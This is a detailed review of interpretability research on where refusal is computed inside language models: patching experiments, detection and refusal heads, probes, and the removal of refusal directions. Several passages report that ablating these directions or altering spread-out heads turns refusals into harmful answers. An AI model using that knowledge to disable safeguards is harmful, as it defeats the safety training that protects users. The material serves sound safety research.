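Researchers also have to choose how much to replace. If a patch replaces the residual stream at every token in a layer, and the two prompts have the same length, later layers receive the same input as in the source run. The model then produces the same output as in that run, so the effect is 1 whichever layer is patched. A patch can reveal differences between layers only if it leaves some tokens or modules unpatched.

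### An early map of refusal in Llama-2

A 2023 experiment used this method on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. Each prompt had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 harmful objects, such as a gun or a virus, and 16 harmless ones, such as a sandwich or a teddy bear. Because only the object changed, differences in phrasing couldn't explain the results. The difference between the scores of "Sorry" and "Sure" separated the two sets cleanly.

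The researchers patched the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and token at a time. Unsurprisingly, the model refused after patches at the object's position in early layers, which amount to replacing "pie" with "bomb", and after patches at the last prompt token in late layers, where the stream already contains most of what determines the next word.

Patches also raised the refusal score in a third region, layers 5 to 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. This region was more informative because the token is the same in every prompt, so any difference between its activations must have come from the request through attention.

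When the researchers patched this token at layer 9, the model refused, but its refusal was still about the harmless object. The patch had therefore carried over something like "this request is harmful" but not the harmful object. The researchers concluded that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately.

Most of the effect at this token came from attention in layers 5 to 10, especially from six heads. Patching only those heads pushed the model towards refusing harmless requests, although an explicit refusal required doubling their outputs. When the heads were suppressed on harmful requests, the model still refused strongly. The heads were thus roughly sufficient for refusal but not necessary, which suggests that Llama-2 has other ways of producing refusals.

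The experiment covered only dangerous objects and used one prompt template. Preliminary tests with other templates gave similar results, and four refusal heads appeared with every template.

### The token right after the harmful word

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of map to 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from different categories of harm. They again patched activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, three consecutive layers at a time, and counted how often the model refused the harmless request.

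Patches before the harmful word had no effect on refusal, as expected, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Patches at the harmful word worked from the shallow layers onwards. Patches at the tokens immediately after it had almost no effect in shallow layers but a strong effect in intermediate ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. Patching worked best in progressively deeper layers for later tokens.

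This diagonal pattern arises because patching a token between the harmful word and the end of the prompt works only after attention has moved information about the harm to that token, and before all of it has been passed on to later tokens. At layer 2, the stored activation may not yet contain this information. At layer 30, the activation may contain it, but the last prompt token has already received what affects refusal from earlier positions. The effect of patching can therefore fall with depth even if the signal at the patched token stays as strong.

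Hu and colleagues then compared the token after the harmful word with the final token, using 160 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the Llama model, patching three layers at a single token caused refusals in just over 60% of cases at the best depth for the token after the harmful word, and in about 30% at the final token. When the patches covered six tokens instead of one, patching the final region caused refusals slightly more often than patching the earlier one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because the last six tokens of a short prompt also include the token after the harmful word.

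Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal soon after the harmful word and that the final token carries only a diluted version. The first claim goes further than the evidence. A patch at the token after "bomb" may transfer only the information that the request is about a bomb, and later layers would then identify the request as harmful and produce a refusal in the ordinary way. In the Llama-2 experiment, the content of the replies was evidence against this explanation, but a count of refusals can't provide such evidence. They also acknowledge that their tests provide evidence of sufficiency only.

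Their heatmaps also show why the choice of outcome measure matters. One of their measures was the loss on the phrase "I'm sorry", which is low when the model assigns the phrase a high probability. Some patches lowered this loss without causing a refusal, because the model began with "I'm" and continued with "happy". A study that measured only the first token would have counted these patches as partial successes.

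For a jailbreak detector, Hu and colleagues selected the layers where the patching effects peaked, which were layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. These boundaries are approximate, and moving the Qwen window two layers in either direction changed detection rates by at most about three percentage points.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

Patching the residual stream shows where information is available, but not which components put it there or use it next. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) tested a connection between two groups of attention heads in six chat models.

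They found *detection heads* by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" in the harmful prompt and "model" in the harmless one. A head's detection score is the attention it gives to the harmful word from the final input token, minus the attention it gives to the harmless replacement. A head that gives 12% of its attention to "bomb" and 2% to "model" scores 0.10. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the early and middle layers.

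To find *refusal heads*, Chu and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the average for helpful replies from the average for refusals. They selected the heads whose outputs pointed most strongly in the resulting direction. These heads act later in the network.

Next, they swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts and measured how much the refusal heads' contribution changed. The table shows the effect as a share of the normal difference between harmful and neutral runs:

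| Model | Neutral outputs into harmful run | Harmful outputs into neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Everything before the detection heads stayed the same, so the change in the refusal heads must have come from the swap. The two groups of heads therefore can't merely be responding to a common earlier cause.

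In every model, adding the detection heads' outputs from a harmful run to a neutral run had a larger effect than removing them from the harmful run. This pattern would arise if other components also signaled harmfulness to the refusal heads. Suppose the refusal heads respond in proportion to the signal they receive, up to a maximum at a signal of 1. On a harmful prompt, the detection heads supply 0.7 and other components supply another 0.7. Removing the detection heads' contribution leaves a signal of 0.7, so the response falls by 30%. Adding that contribution to a neutral prompt raises the response from 0 to 70%. These invented figures are close to the results for Llama-2 and Mistral.

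In Llama-3, unlike the other models, removing the harmful outputs had almost no effect on the refusal heads, even though the model replied safely to every plain harmful prompt in the same study. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. The normal difference between harmful and neutral runs was also much smaller in Llama-3, so effects measured as a percentage of that difference are less reliable.

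The selection method doesn't establish that the "detection heads" detect harmfulness. A head that attends to "bomb" may pass on which word it is, and a later component may register it as harmful. The experiment also measures what the refusal heads add to the residual stream, so it doesn't show how many replies would have changed.

A related test suggests that attention is only part of the pathway. Chu and colleagues switched off small fractions of the network's components and measured how much the refusal heads' contribution fell. It fell more when they switched off the MLP neurons they had linked to refusal than when they switched off the detection heads. Switching off random components had little effect.

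### A gate head near the middle

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that connect detection to the response and proposed the following sequence for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. A detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. One head at layer 17, which Frank calls the *gate*, responds to this signal and triggers later heads, including three at layers 22 and 23, that amplify it toward refusal. The gate attends to the sensitive word in the prompt, while the amplifying heads mostly attend to formatting and position tokens.

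The gate is hard to find from its direct effect on the output. It ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads in how much its own output favoured refusal words over the words of an ordinary answer. Frank therefore patched ten candidate heads from an earlier screening step. Each sensitive prompt had a matched control prompt with an ordinary answer, and the model assigns that answer a lower probability after the sensitive prompt than after the control. Frank measured how much of this gap each head could close or create when its output was swapped in.

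| Model | Gate layer | Control output into sensitive run | Sensitive output into control run | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small. In Qwen3-8B, the gate accounts for about one hundredth of the gap. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 10,000 random sign reassignments produced a combined effect as large. The last column supports the proposed order, because most of the later heads Frank tested contributed less to refusal when the gate was missing. But Frank tested only ten candidates, so a head that the screening missed could matter more.

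The Qwen results may also be weak evidence about how models refuse harmful requests. The prompts concerned politically sensitive topics in China, and the model refused only 9 of 120. It answered most of the others in other ways, including evasively. A head that changes the likelihood of an ordinary answer to such prompts might therefore affect evasion or propaganda as much as refusal.

Phi-4-mini provides a more direct test, because Frank used harmful requests and people judged the replies without knowing the condition:

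| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads spread across layers | 8 of 33 |

Altering the gate or a group of heads in one layer had no clear effect, but altering a group spread across layers had a large effect. So refusal in Phi-4-mini does not depend solely on the head with the strongest patching effect. In Gemma-2-2B, even altering a larger group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

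Frank also screened nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters. The most promising head in each accounted for 1.0% to 4.7% of the gap. In each of four pairs of related models, a second measure of how much a single head matters was lower in the larger model. Single heads may therefore be even less informative about where refusal happens in large models.

### Why some studies find the largest effects in late layers

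In two studies, the largest effects occurred in much deeper layers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways, using example replies, examples with added written reasoning, or preferences between replies (ORPO). They then replaced activations in harmful runs with harmless ones and calculated the normalised effect, although they call the altered run the "source" and the run that supplies the activations the "target".

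The effect was largest in late layers for every combination of model and method. In Llama models trained on example replies or preferences, it was lowest at layer 12 and rose gradually from there. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the early layers as recognising harmful words and the layers from 16 onwards as carrying out the refusal.

A late peak is weak evidence for this division. If the patch includes the last prompt token, its effect should approach 1 near the end of the network, since the stream at that token determines the next word. The Llama-2 heatmap had the same unsurprising region. Most of the models also showed a positive effect at the first layer, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the base models already had concepts of harm. But patching the request at the first layer mostly replaces its words, so it would have an effect even in a model with no such concepts.

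The paper's steering experiments give further reason to doubt that the last layers matter most. They added a refusal direction at two sets of layers and measured the fall in successful jailbreaks. One set had the largest patching effects, and the other had the largest relative difference between harmful and harmless activations.

| Model and training | Fall at layers with the largest activation difference | Fall at layers with the largest patching effect |
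|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, examples with reasoning | 18.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, examples only | 8 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 28.2 points | 10.8 points |

In the first Gemma model, which has 42 layers, layers 22 to 26 were more effective than the layers with the largest patching effects, which were 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40. Earlier changes again have more layers left to act through, with 17 after layer 24 but only one after layer 40. Part of the advantage may also arise because the researchers chose layers 22 to 26 for their long refusal directions, and adding a longer vector is a stronger intervention.

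The training method did change which late components mattered. After Llama was trained on example replies, the component with the largest effect was an attention head at layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with written reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP in the last layer, which promoted refusal with an effect of 0.90. These rankings call for some caution because when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer.

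Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also put harmless activations into harmful runs, this time in six Qwen and Llama models. Instead of a refusal score, they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The distance D between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences, which lies between 0 and 2. The effect of a patch is

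effect = D(harmful, harmless) − D(patched, harmless)

Ganguli and Moraffah measured the effect of a swap by how much it reduced the distance to the harmless run. A drop from 1.40 to 1.25, for example, is an effect of 0.15, about the size they found for some late MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all six models, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative at the final layer. MLPs had larger positive effects than attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in late layers, mainly through the MLPs.

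The reported layer results don't fit the described intervention, which replaces all hidden states at a layer with those from the harmless prompt. For prompts of equal length, this should reproduce the harmless output exactly, so the effect should be equally large and positive at every layer. In particular, it can't be negative at the final layer. Either the patches must have been partial or the tokens of the two prompts must have been misaligned, perhaps because a replaced word had a different number of tokens. Either problem would make the differences between layers hard to interpret.

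The outcome is also a poor guide to refusal, because four of the six models are base models without safety training. In these models, the distance mostly reflects how differently they continue a text about a bomb and a text about something harmless. Late layers would affect this distance even if the model never refused.

### Which layers recur

Putting the results on a common scale separates the late peaks from the rest:

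| Model | What the researchers swapped | Layers with the clearest effect | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Stream at the first token after the request | 5–15 | 0.16–0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stream at individual tokens (Hu and colleagues) | 5–15 | 0.16–0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | Stream at individual tokens (Hu and colleagues) | 10–20 | 0.32–0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stream at individual tokens (Hu and colleagues) | 10–20 | 0.37–0.74 |
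| Phi-4-mini | Single attention heads (Frank) | 13 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single attention heads (Frank) | 17 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Single attention heads (Frank) | 13 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on example replies | Residual stream (Nguyen and colleagues) | 37–41 | 0.90–1 |

Depths between about 0.4 and 0.5 fall within or close to the range for every model except the last. The two Llama models have the same range, although different researchers tested them with different prompts. Arditi and colleagues also selected their refusal directions for Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B from this range, at layers 14 and 12 respectively. The MLPs that Weng and colleagues found to matter when they restored activations downstream are at similar or somewhat greater depths.

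The agreement is encouraging but loose. An 11-layer window covers about a third of a 32-layer model, so such windows are likely to overlap somewhat even if the underlying mechanisms differ. All the models in the table have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Patches to the residual stream and patches to single attention heads need not work at exactly the same layers. A residual-stream patch carries everything that earlier layers have added, so it can work at layer 15 even if attention supplied the key information at layer 8. A patch to one head's output carries only what that head adds, and it can fail because other heads supply the same information. In the Llama-2 experiment, patching the stream at the template token had an effect up to layer 15, while most of the attention that produced the signal was in layers 5 to 10.

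The results also depend on which outcome is measured, and only some of these experiments counted actual refusals. Although the gate in Phi-4-mini accounted for about 3% of the gap in how likely the ordinary answer was, altering it had no clear effect on the replies. But a small change in the refusal score can reverse the reply to a borderline request.

Copying weights instead of activations gives yet another result. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights, and layers 8 to 11 were the most useful starting point in all six searches. In a larger test, however, those four layers alone restored only 13 of 100 refusals, compared with 61 for all the MLPs together. The method locates weights where safety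 training stored its changes, rather than the activations that carry a refusal through the network.

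## Does a readable signal at a layer mean that the decision is made there?

A readable signal at a layer does not by itself mean that the decision is made there. Information that a probe can read at one layer may affect the reply only through later layers, or not at all. In one audio language model, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at layer 8 of 28, but removing the separating direction there hardly changed the model's tendency to refuse.

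Two findings support a closer link between the readable signal and the decision. Harmful and harmless prompts separate early in every model tested with the usual datasets, and directions computed from such separations can change a model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues made Llama-3 refuse most harmless requests by adding a harmfulness direction, so later layers must respond to that direction.

Mohammad and Bayazıt removed their harm direction from one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Refusals fell most when they removed it at the layer where the cosine with the harm direction rises most steeply, and they conclude that the model determines its safety behaviour there. They report that removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered the refusal rate by only 5 to 8 points, although their table shows a fall of 2.5 points for one model at layer 4. In Llama, the cosine is higher near the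 end of the network than in the middle. If the decision were made where the signal is strongest, removal at layer 30 should have reduced refusals more than removal in the middle layers.

Readability and influence do coincide in *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), which studied models that take images as well as text and sometimes decline to answer for safety reasons. The later layers aligned more strongly with refusal, and suppressing refusal there also changed behaviour most. However, because this result concerns a refusal signal, it provides little evidence about early layers where only harmfulness is readable.

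A signal may be readable at a layer that plays no part in the decision, because the residual stream can carry it through many layers that never use it. Models also answer some harmful requests that they seem to represent as harmful. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) grouped the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts into clusters of near neighbours. Of the 78 harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered, 75 fell in clusters with no harmless prompts, as did 32 of the 34 that Gemma-2-2B answered. Wording probably explains part of this, but clusters based on word counts isolated only 27% of the harmful prompts. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that recognising harm and refusing are separable signals that become more distinct with depth.

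### Four claims about a decision

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "decision", which can stand for four different claims about a layer:

| Claim | How to test it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about harm is present | Train a probe and test it on new prompts | The probe beats chance and a text-only classifier |
| The signal is sufficient for refusal | Add it to a harmless run, or patch it in | The model refuses a harmless request |
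| The signal is necessary for refusal | Remove it from a harmful run | The model stops refusing |
| The outcome is settled | Leave the layer alone and change later ones | The model still refuses |

A model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so if it always picks the most likely next token, the prompt alone determines the reply. In that sense, every refusal is settled before the first layer. A probe at layer 10 that predicts refusals perfectly doesn't show that the decision has been made by that layer, because layers 11 onwards may make it in a predictable way. The claim that refusal is decided by layer 10 is informative only if refusal survives changes to those later layers.

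Researchers worked out the test of necessity for grammar, before anyone applied it to refusal. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trained linear probes to detect linguistic properties in a language model's activations, removed what the probes had found, and measured how well the model still predicted words. For a direction w of length 1, removal means

h̃ = h − (w · h)w

which leaves an activation with no component along w. Removing information about grammatical relations cost 87.0 points of word-prediction accuracy, while removing information about named entities cost 10.8. Across properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. With so few properties the true correlation could be much larger, but high accuracy clearly didn't guarantee a large effect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 by discarding the attention heads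 that mattered most for each property. It acknowledges that those heads may have carried other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four requirements for showing that a model uses a piece of information. The model must contain the information, perform worse without it, lose more performance than it would if an equal amount of random information were removed, and recover when the information is restored. A layer-by-layer probe curve tests only the first requirement.

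### A direct comparison of reading and removing

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) applies nearly the whole test to refusal. The models it studies add a speech module to a safety-trained text model. A synthetic voice read out 588 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Foo and Lee paired each request with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a prompt about how incident responders contain it.

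At each layer they tested, Foo and Lee used ten categories of harm to compute the difference-of-means direction at the last prompt token. They then removed the component along that direction from every token at that layer alone, rescaled the activations to their original length, and measured the effect on 238 requests from four other categories. Arditi and colleagues had removed a single direction from all layers at once, which can't show where the model depends on it.

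The outcome was a *refusal margin*, which has the same form as Weng and colleagues' Refusal Evidence Score (the log-odds of a refusal opening against a compliant one) but comes from the model's final output. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, the results were:

| Where Foo and Lee removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
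| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

Projection onto the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.997 at every layer compared, including layer 8. But removing the direction at layer 8 had an effect of −0.103, about a seventieth of the effect at layer 16.

The average margin of 6.85 before any change means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opening. Removal at layer 8 lowers the odds to about 850 to 1. Removal at layer 16 lowers the margin to −0.25, which slightly favours a compliant opening.

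The controls suggest that the effect at layer 16 is specific to this direction. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. When Foo and Lee removed the component and then restored each prompt's original value, the margin regained 95% of what it had lost. Adding the direction to harmless prompts raised their margin by 7.24, so at this layer the direction was close to both necessary and sufficient for a refusal opening. The finding probably carries over to text models, because a direction computed from written prompts had 99% of the effect of the one computed from speech.

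It is less clear that the direction represents harmfulness. The harmful requests were ordinary commands, while the harmless prompts came from templates, so the direction could partly track this difference in form. With natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, though it was still much larger than the effect at layer 8 (−0.03). Foo and Lee also computed directions that separated two sets of harmless prompts. Removing these directions shifted the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 in the largest of eight cases, about as much as in the XSTest result at layer 16. Foo and Lee therefore describe the original direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness.

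Layer 8 may also matter less partly because its signal is weaker, a difference that an AUC so close to 1 would hide.

A large change in the margin doesn't always change the reply:

| Model | Margin before | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

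*Results for the four models that Foo and Lee tested on held-out categories of harm.*

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so they may still have refused after the same loss. Foo and Lee measured the starting margins and the changes in separate runs, so subtracting one from the other gives only an approximate result. Still, someone who counted harmful answers would conclude that the direction is necessary in Qwen2.5-Omni and unnecessary in DeSTA2.5, even though the two models' margins seem to have fallen by similar amounts.

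### Why refusal can survive the loss of an early signal

A small invented model reproduces the main contrast. One of its layers copies 0.2 units of a harm signal from the request to the last prompt token, and a later layer copies another 1.8. The model refuses if the total exceeds 1. Harmless prompts have a signal of 0, and random variation between prompts has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | After the first copy | After the second copy |
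|---|---|---|
| Signal in a harmful prompt | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gap d (standard deviations) | 4 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Signal left at the end after removal here | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reply after removal here | Refusal | Compliance |

A probe works well after the first copy because there is so little noise. Removing the signal there doesn't stop refusal, because the later layer still adds 1.8. Removing it after the second copy does, because that deletes everything accumulated so far. The early copy can still matter if the later layer copies less. If the later layer copied only 0.9, the total would be 1.1 and the model would still refuse, but removing the early 0.2 would make it comply.

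This is *redundancy*, in which another part of the model supplies enough of the signal whether or not the first part works. Another possibility is *self-repair*, in which a later component responds to the loss by doing more than usual. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in language models recalling facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when one attention head is disabled. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next word, but disabling it lowers the final score by only 1.4, the rest of the model has made up 0.6. Such repair was common but incomplete. It appeared even for heads in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate and the final normalisation is the likely cause.

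Foo and Lee found that removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01, compared with −7.07 for layer 16 alone in the same run. They suggest self-repair as one possible explanation of the joint result, since later layers may restore the signal after a single removal but not after eight. But they also point out that the eight layers include layer 15, which has a large effect on its own.

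Simple accumulation would give the same pattern without any repair. Suppose each layer from 8 to 15 copies 0.25 units of the signal, for a total of 2.0. Removing the signal at layer 8 leaves the 1.75 that the next seven layers supply. Removing it at layer 15 deletes all 2.0, so removing it at all eight layers would have no further effect. Comparing these two removals in Qwen2.5-Omni would show how much removal at the other seven layers adds, and a joint removal that stopped at layer 13 would be a cleaner test of the early layers.

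Even with this uncertainty, the joint result shows that layers before 16 contribute to refusal. Foo and Lee left layers 16 to 28 untouched, but those layers could not restore most of the margin, so they depend on what comes through layers 8 to 15. Someone who tested only layers 8 and 16, one at a time, could easily conclude that refusal begins at layer 16. A layer-by-layer removal test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also suggests that refusal is spread redundantly across the network, with no single layer necessary.

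Removal at layer 8 might also do little because Foo and Lee computed each direction at the last prompt token but removed it from all tokens. Information about harm may lie along a different direction at the request's own tokens. In the related text model Qwen-2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues found that the directions at the end of the instruction and at the end of the template had little in common across most layers. Removal at layer 8 could therefore leave much of the information intact at the request's tokens, and attention could copy it later. The small effect is evidence about only one direction at layer 8, and the model may depend on other information about harm at that layer.

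### Can later layers still overturn the outcome?

*SafeDepth* tests whether refusal is settled once harm is readable. In a Llama-based model that can skip layers, a probe on the final input token detected harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the probe still classified the prompt as harmful at layer 20.

The researchers then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model read the prompt. Skipping one layer turned refusal into harmful compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer. In one other case, running a layer that the model had skipped turned compliance into refusal. For example, the probe at layer 16 placed a request for a fake news report about a government disaster firmly on the harmful side, but the model refused when layer 21 ran and complied when it didn't. For these prompts, layers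 after layer 16 could still change the outcome.

Skipping one layer reversed only 6 of 176 refusals, or about 3%. The other refusals may have been settled before the skipped layer, or the later layers may be redundant enough that the model can do without any one of them. Skipping several layers at once would help to distinguish these explanations. The two examples that the paper prints, the fake report and an exposé based on unverified claims, seem milder than many benchmark requests, and a refusal near the boundary between refusing and complying is easier to overturn.

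Late layers can also change the form of a refusal while the model continues to object. In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that switching off refusal-related features at layer 31 of 42 turned replies such as "I cannot provide instructions" into impersonal warnings about the danger. Researchers who measure refusal by counting stock phrases might mistake this change for a loss of refusals.

They also found that different kinds of refusal depend on different layers. Unlike the features linked to harmful requests, those linked to self-referential prompts already mattered at layer 9. Switching them off there raised compliance by 0.35 on the five-point scale, and the effect stayed roughly level through layer 31.

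### Detection without action

A model might also detect a topic without this triggering a refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) looks for such cases using questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square. It divides the process into detecting a topic, *routing* it to a type of response, and producing that response. On this account, post-training mainly teaches the routing.

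Frank trained linear classifiers to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls, and they scored 100% at every layer tested in nine models. But classifiers that separated food from technology also scored 100%, and in Qwen3-8B so did classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, from layer 3 onwards. Frank scored all these classifiers on their training prompts. On held-out prompts, classifiers trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while those trained on the real labels scored 73% to 100% across eight models. Only the held-out scores are evidence that the models represent political sensitivity.

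Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B. Its activations separated the sensitive prompts from the controls, but it refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese. In Frank's account, the model detects the topic, but post-training never taught it to act on that detection.

The example is plausible but poorly documented. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, and the table of held-out scores doesn't include it. The evidence that Yi detects the topic may therefore be the kind of training accuracy that Frank dismisses. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that detecting the topic has no effect on Yi's answers, since other models in the study gave slanted answers to the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the Chinese questions in one test but answered 94% of them with propaganda framing.

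A similar gap may exist for properties unrelated to safety. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor but never stated their credentials, so each had to infer the other's expertise. Okamoto and Sarti trained probes to predict the partner's level from the activations just before each turn. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. A classifier using text features, such as sentence length and hedging words, reached 32%.

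They then compared conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise. At a chosen layer, they added the difference between the two runs' activations to one run and measured how far a probe's output at the last layer moved towards its value in the other run. A value of 1 means the output reached the other run's value.

| Layer | Effect on the last-layer probe |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.86 |
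| 40 and later | Above 0.90 |

Expertise was most readable at the layers where changing it had almost no lasting effect. A random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise with depth.

The late-layer half of this result is less impressive than it looks, because adding the full difference is the same as replacing the activation, and replacing it at the final position has an effect near 1 in late layers of any model, as in the patching studies of refusal. The outcome was also measured with a probe, at a depth where expertise was barely readable, rather than by a change in what the model wrote. Okamoto and Sarti report that late changes replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, but this is hard to reconcile with their measure of the overall change in next-token probabilities, which was only about 10⁻⁸. The weak effect at layer 8 is more useful, since it shows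 that a probe's best layer can be a poor place to intervene.

### Removal can mislead too

If probes can't locate a decision, removing signals may not locate it reliably either. Removal can give the wrong answer for more than one reason, including redundancy.

Setting the component along a direction to zero doesn't necessarily make a harmful prompt look harmless. Suppose harmful prompts average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average −4, and the model refuses whenever the value is above −2. The model still refuses when the value is set to 0, but it stops refusing when the value is set to the harmless average of −4. A researcher who tried only zero would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction.

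Rumbelow found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the harmful component of the activations at layer 14 left compliance with 32 harmful requests at 0%, while substituting the harmless average raised it to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 34% and 91%. A layer's readability also poorly predicts its influence on compliance. At two layers where harmful and harmless prompts separated most clearly, the substitution produced compliance of only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama.

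Removing a refusal direction can increase refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed one at layer 16 of OLMo-3-Instruct, and the model then refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Removing a direction linked to moral judgement also increased refusals, by 12. The paper does not settle how to interpret the judgement result, and it bases its main causal claim on swapped activations instead.

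An intervention may also remove more than its target. When Frank tried to suppress the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often got the facts wrong. It described the wrong event in 39% of replies, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Frank concludes that this model stores political sensitivity and factual knowledge together. The errors may instead have occurred because the intervention was too strong. Subtracting the component along the direction once would remove it, but Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times the component, which reverses it. Subtracting 8 times the component turns a value of 3 into −21, which is probably far outside the range later layers normally receive.

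Even when a model uses the information, the probe's direction may not match what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model labelled statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They broke the activations down into features and compared those the probe weighted most with those that most affected the answer. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only the probe favoured and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 9%.

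*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the removal method assumes researchers can find a property and erase it cleanly. If the probe's direction mixes features the model uses with features it doesn't, erasing that direction can miss part of what the model uses.

A causal effect also doesn't show what information an activation carries. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects and compared probing with activation patching at each of its 12 layers. In the final layers, probes could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations of image patches that contained objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still gathering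 partial information from the objects at that depth. If refusal works similarly, some layers that help produce it may have unremarkable probe scores, and a search that starts from the most readable layers would miss them.
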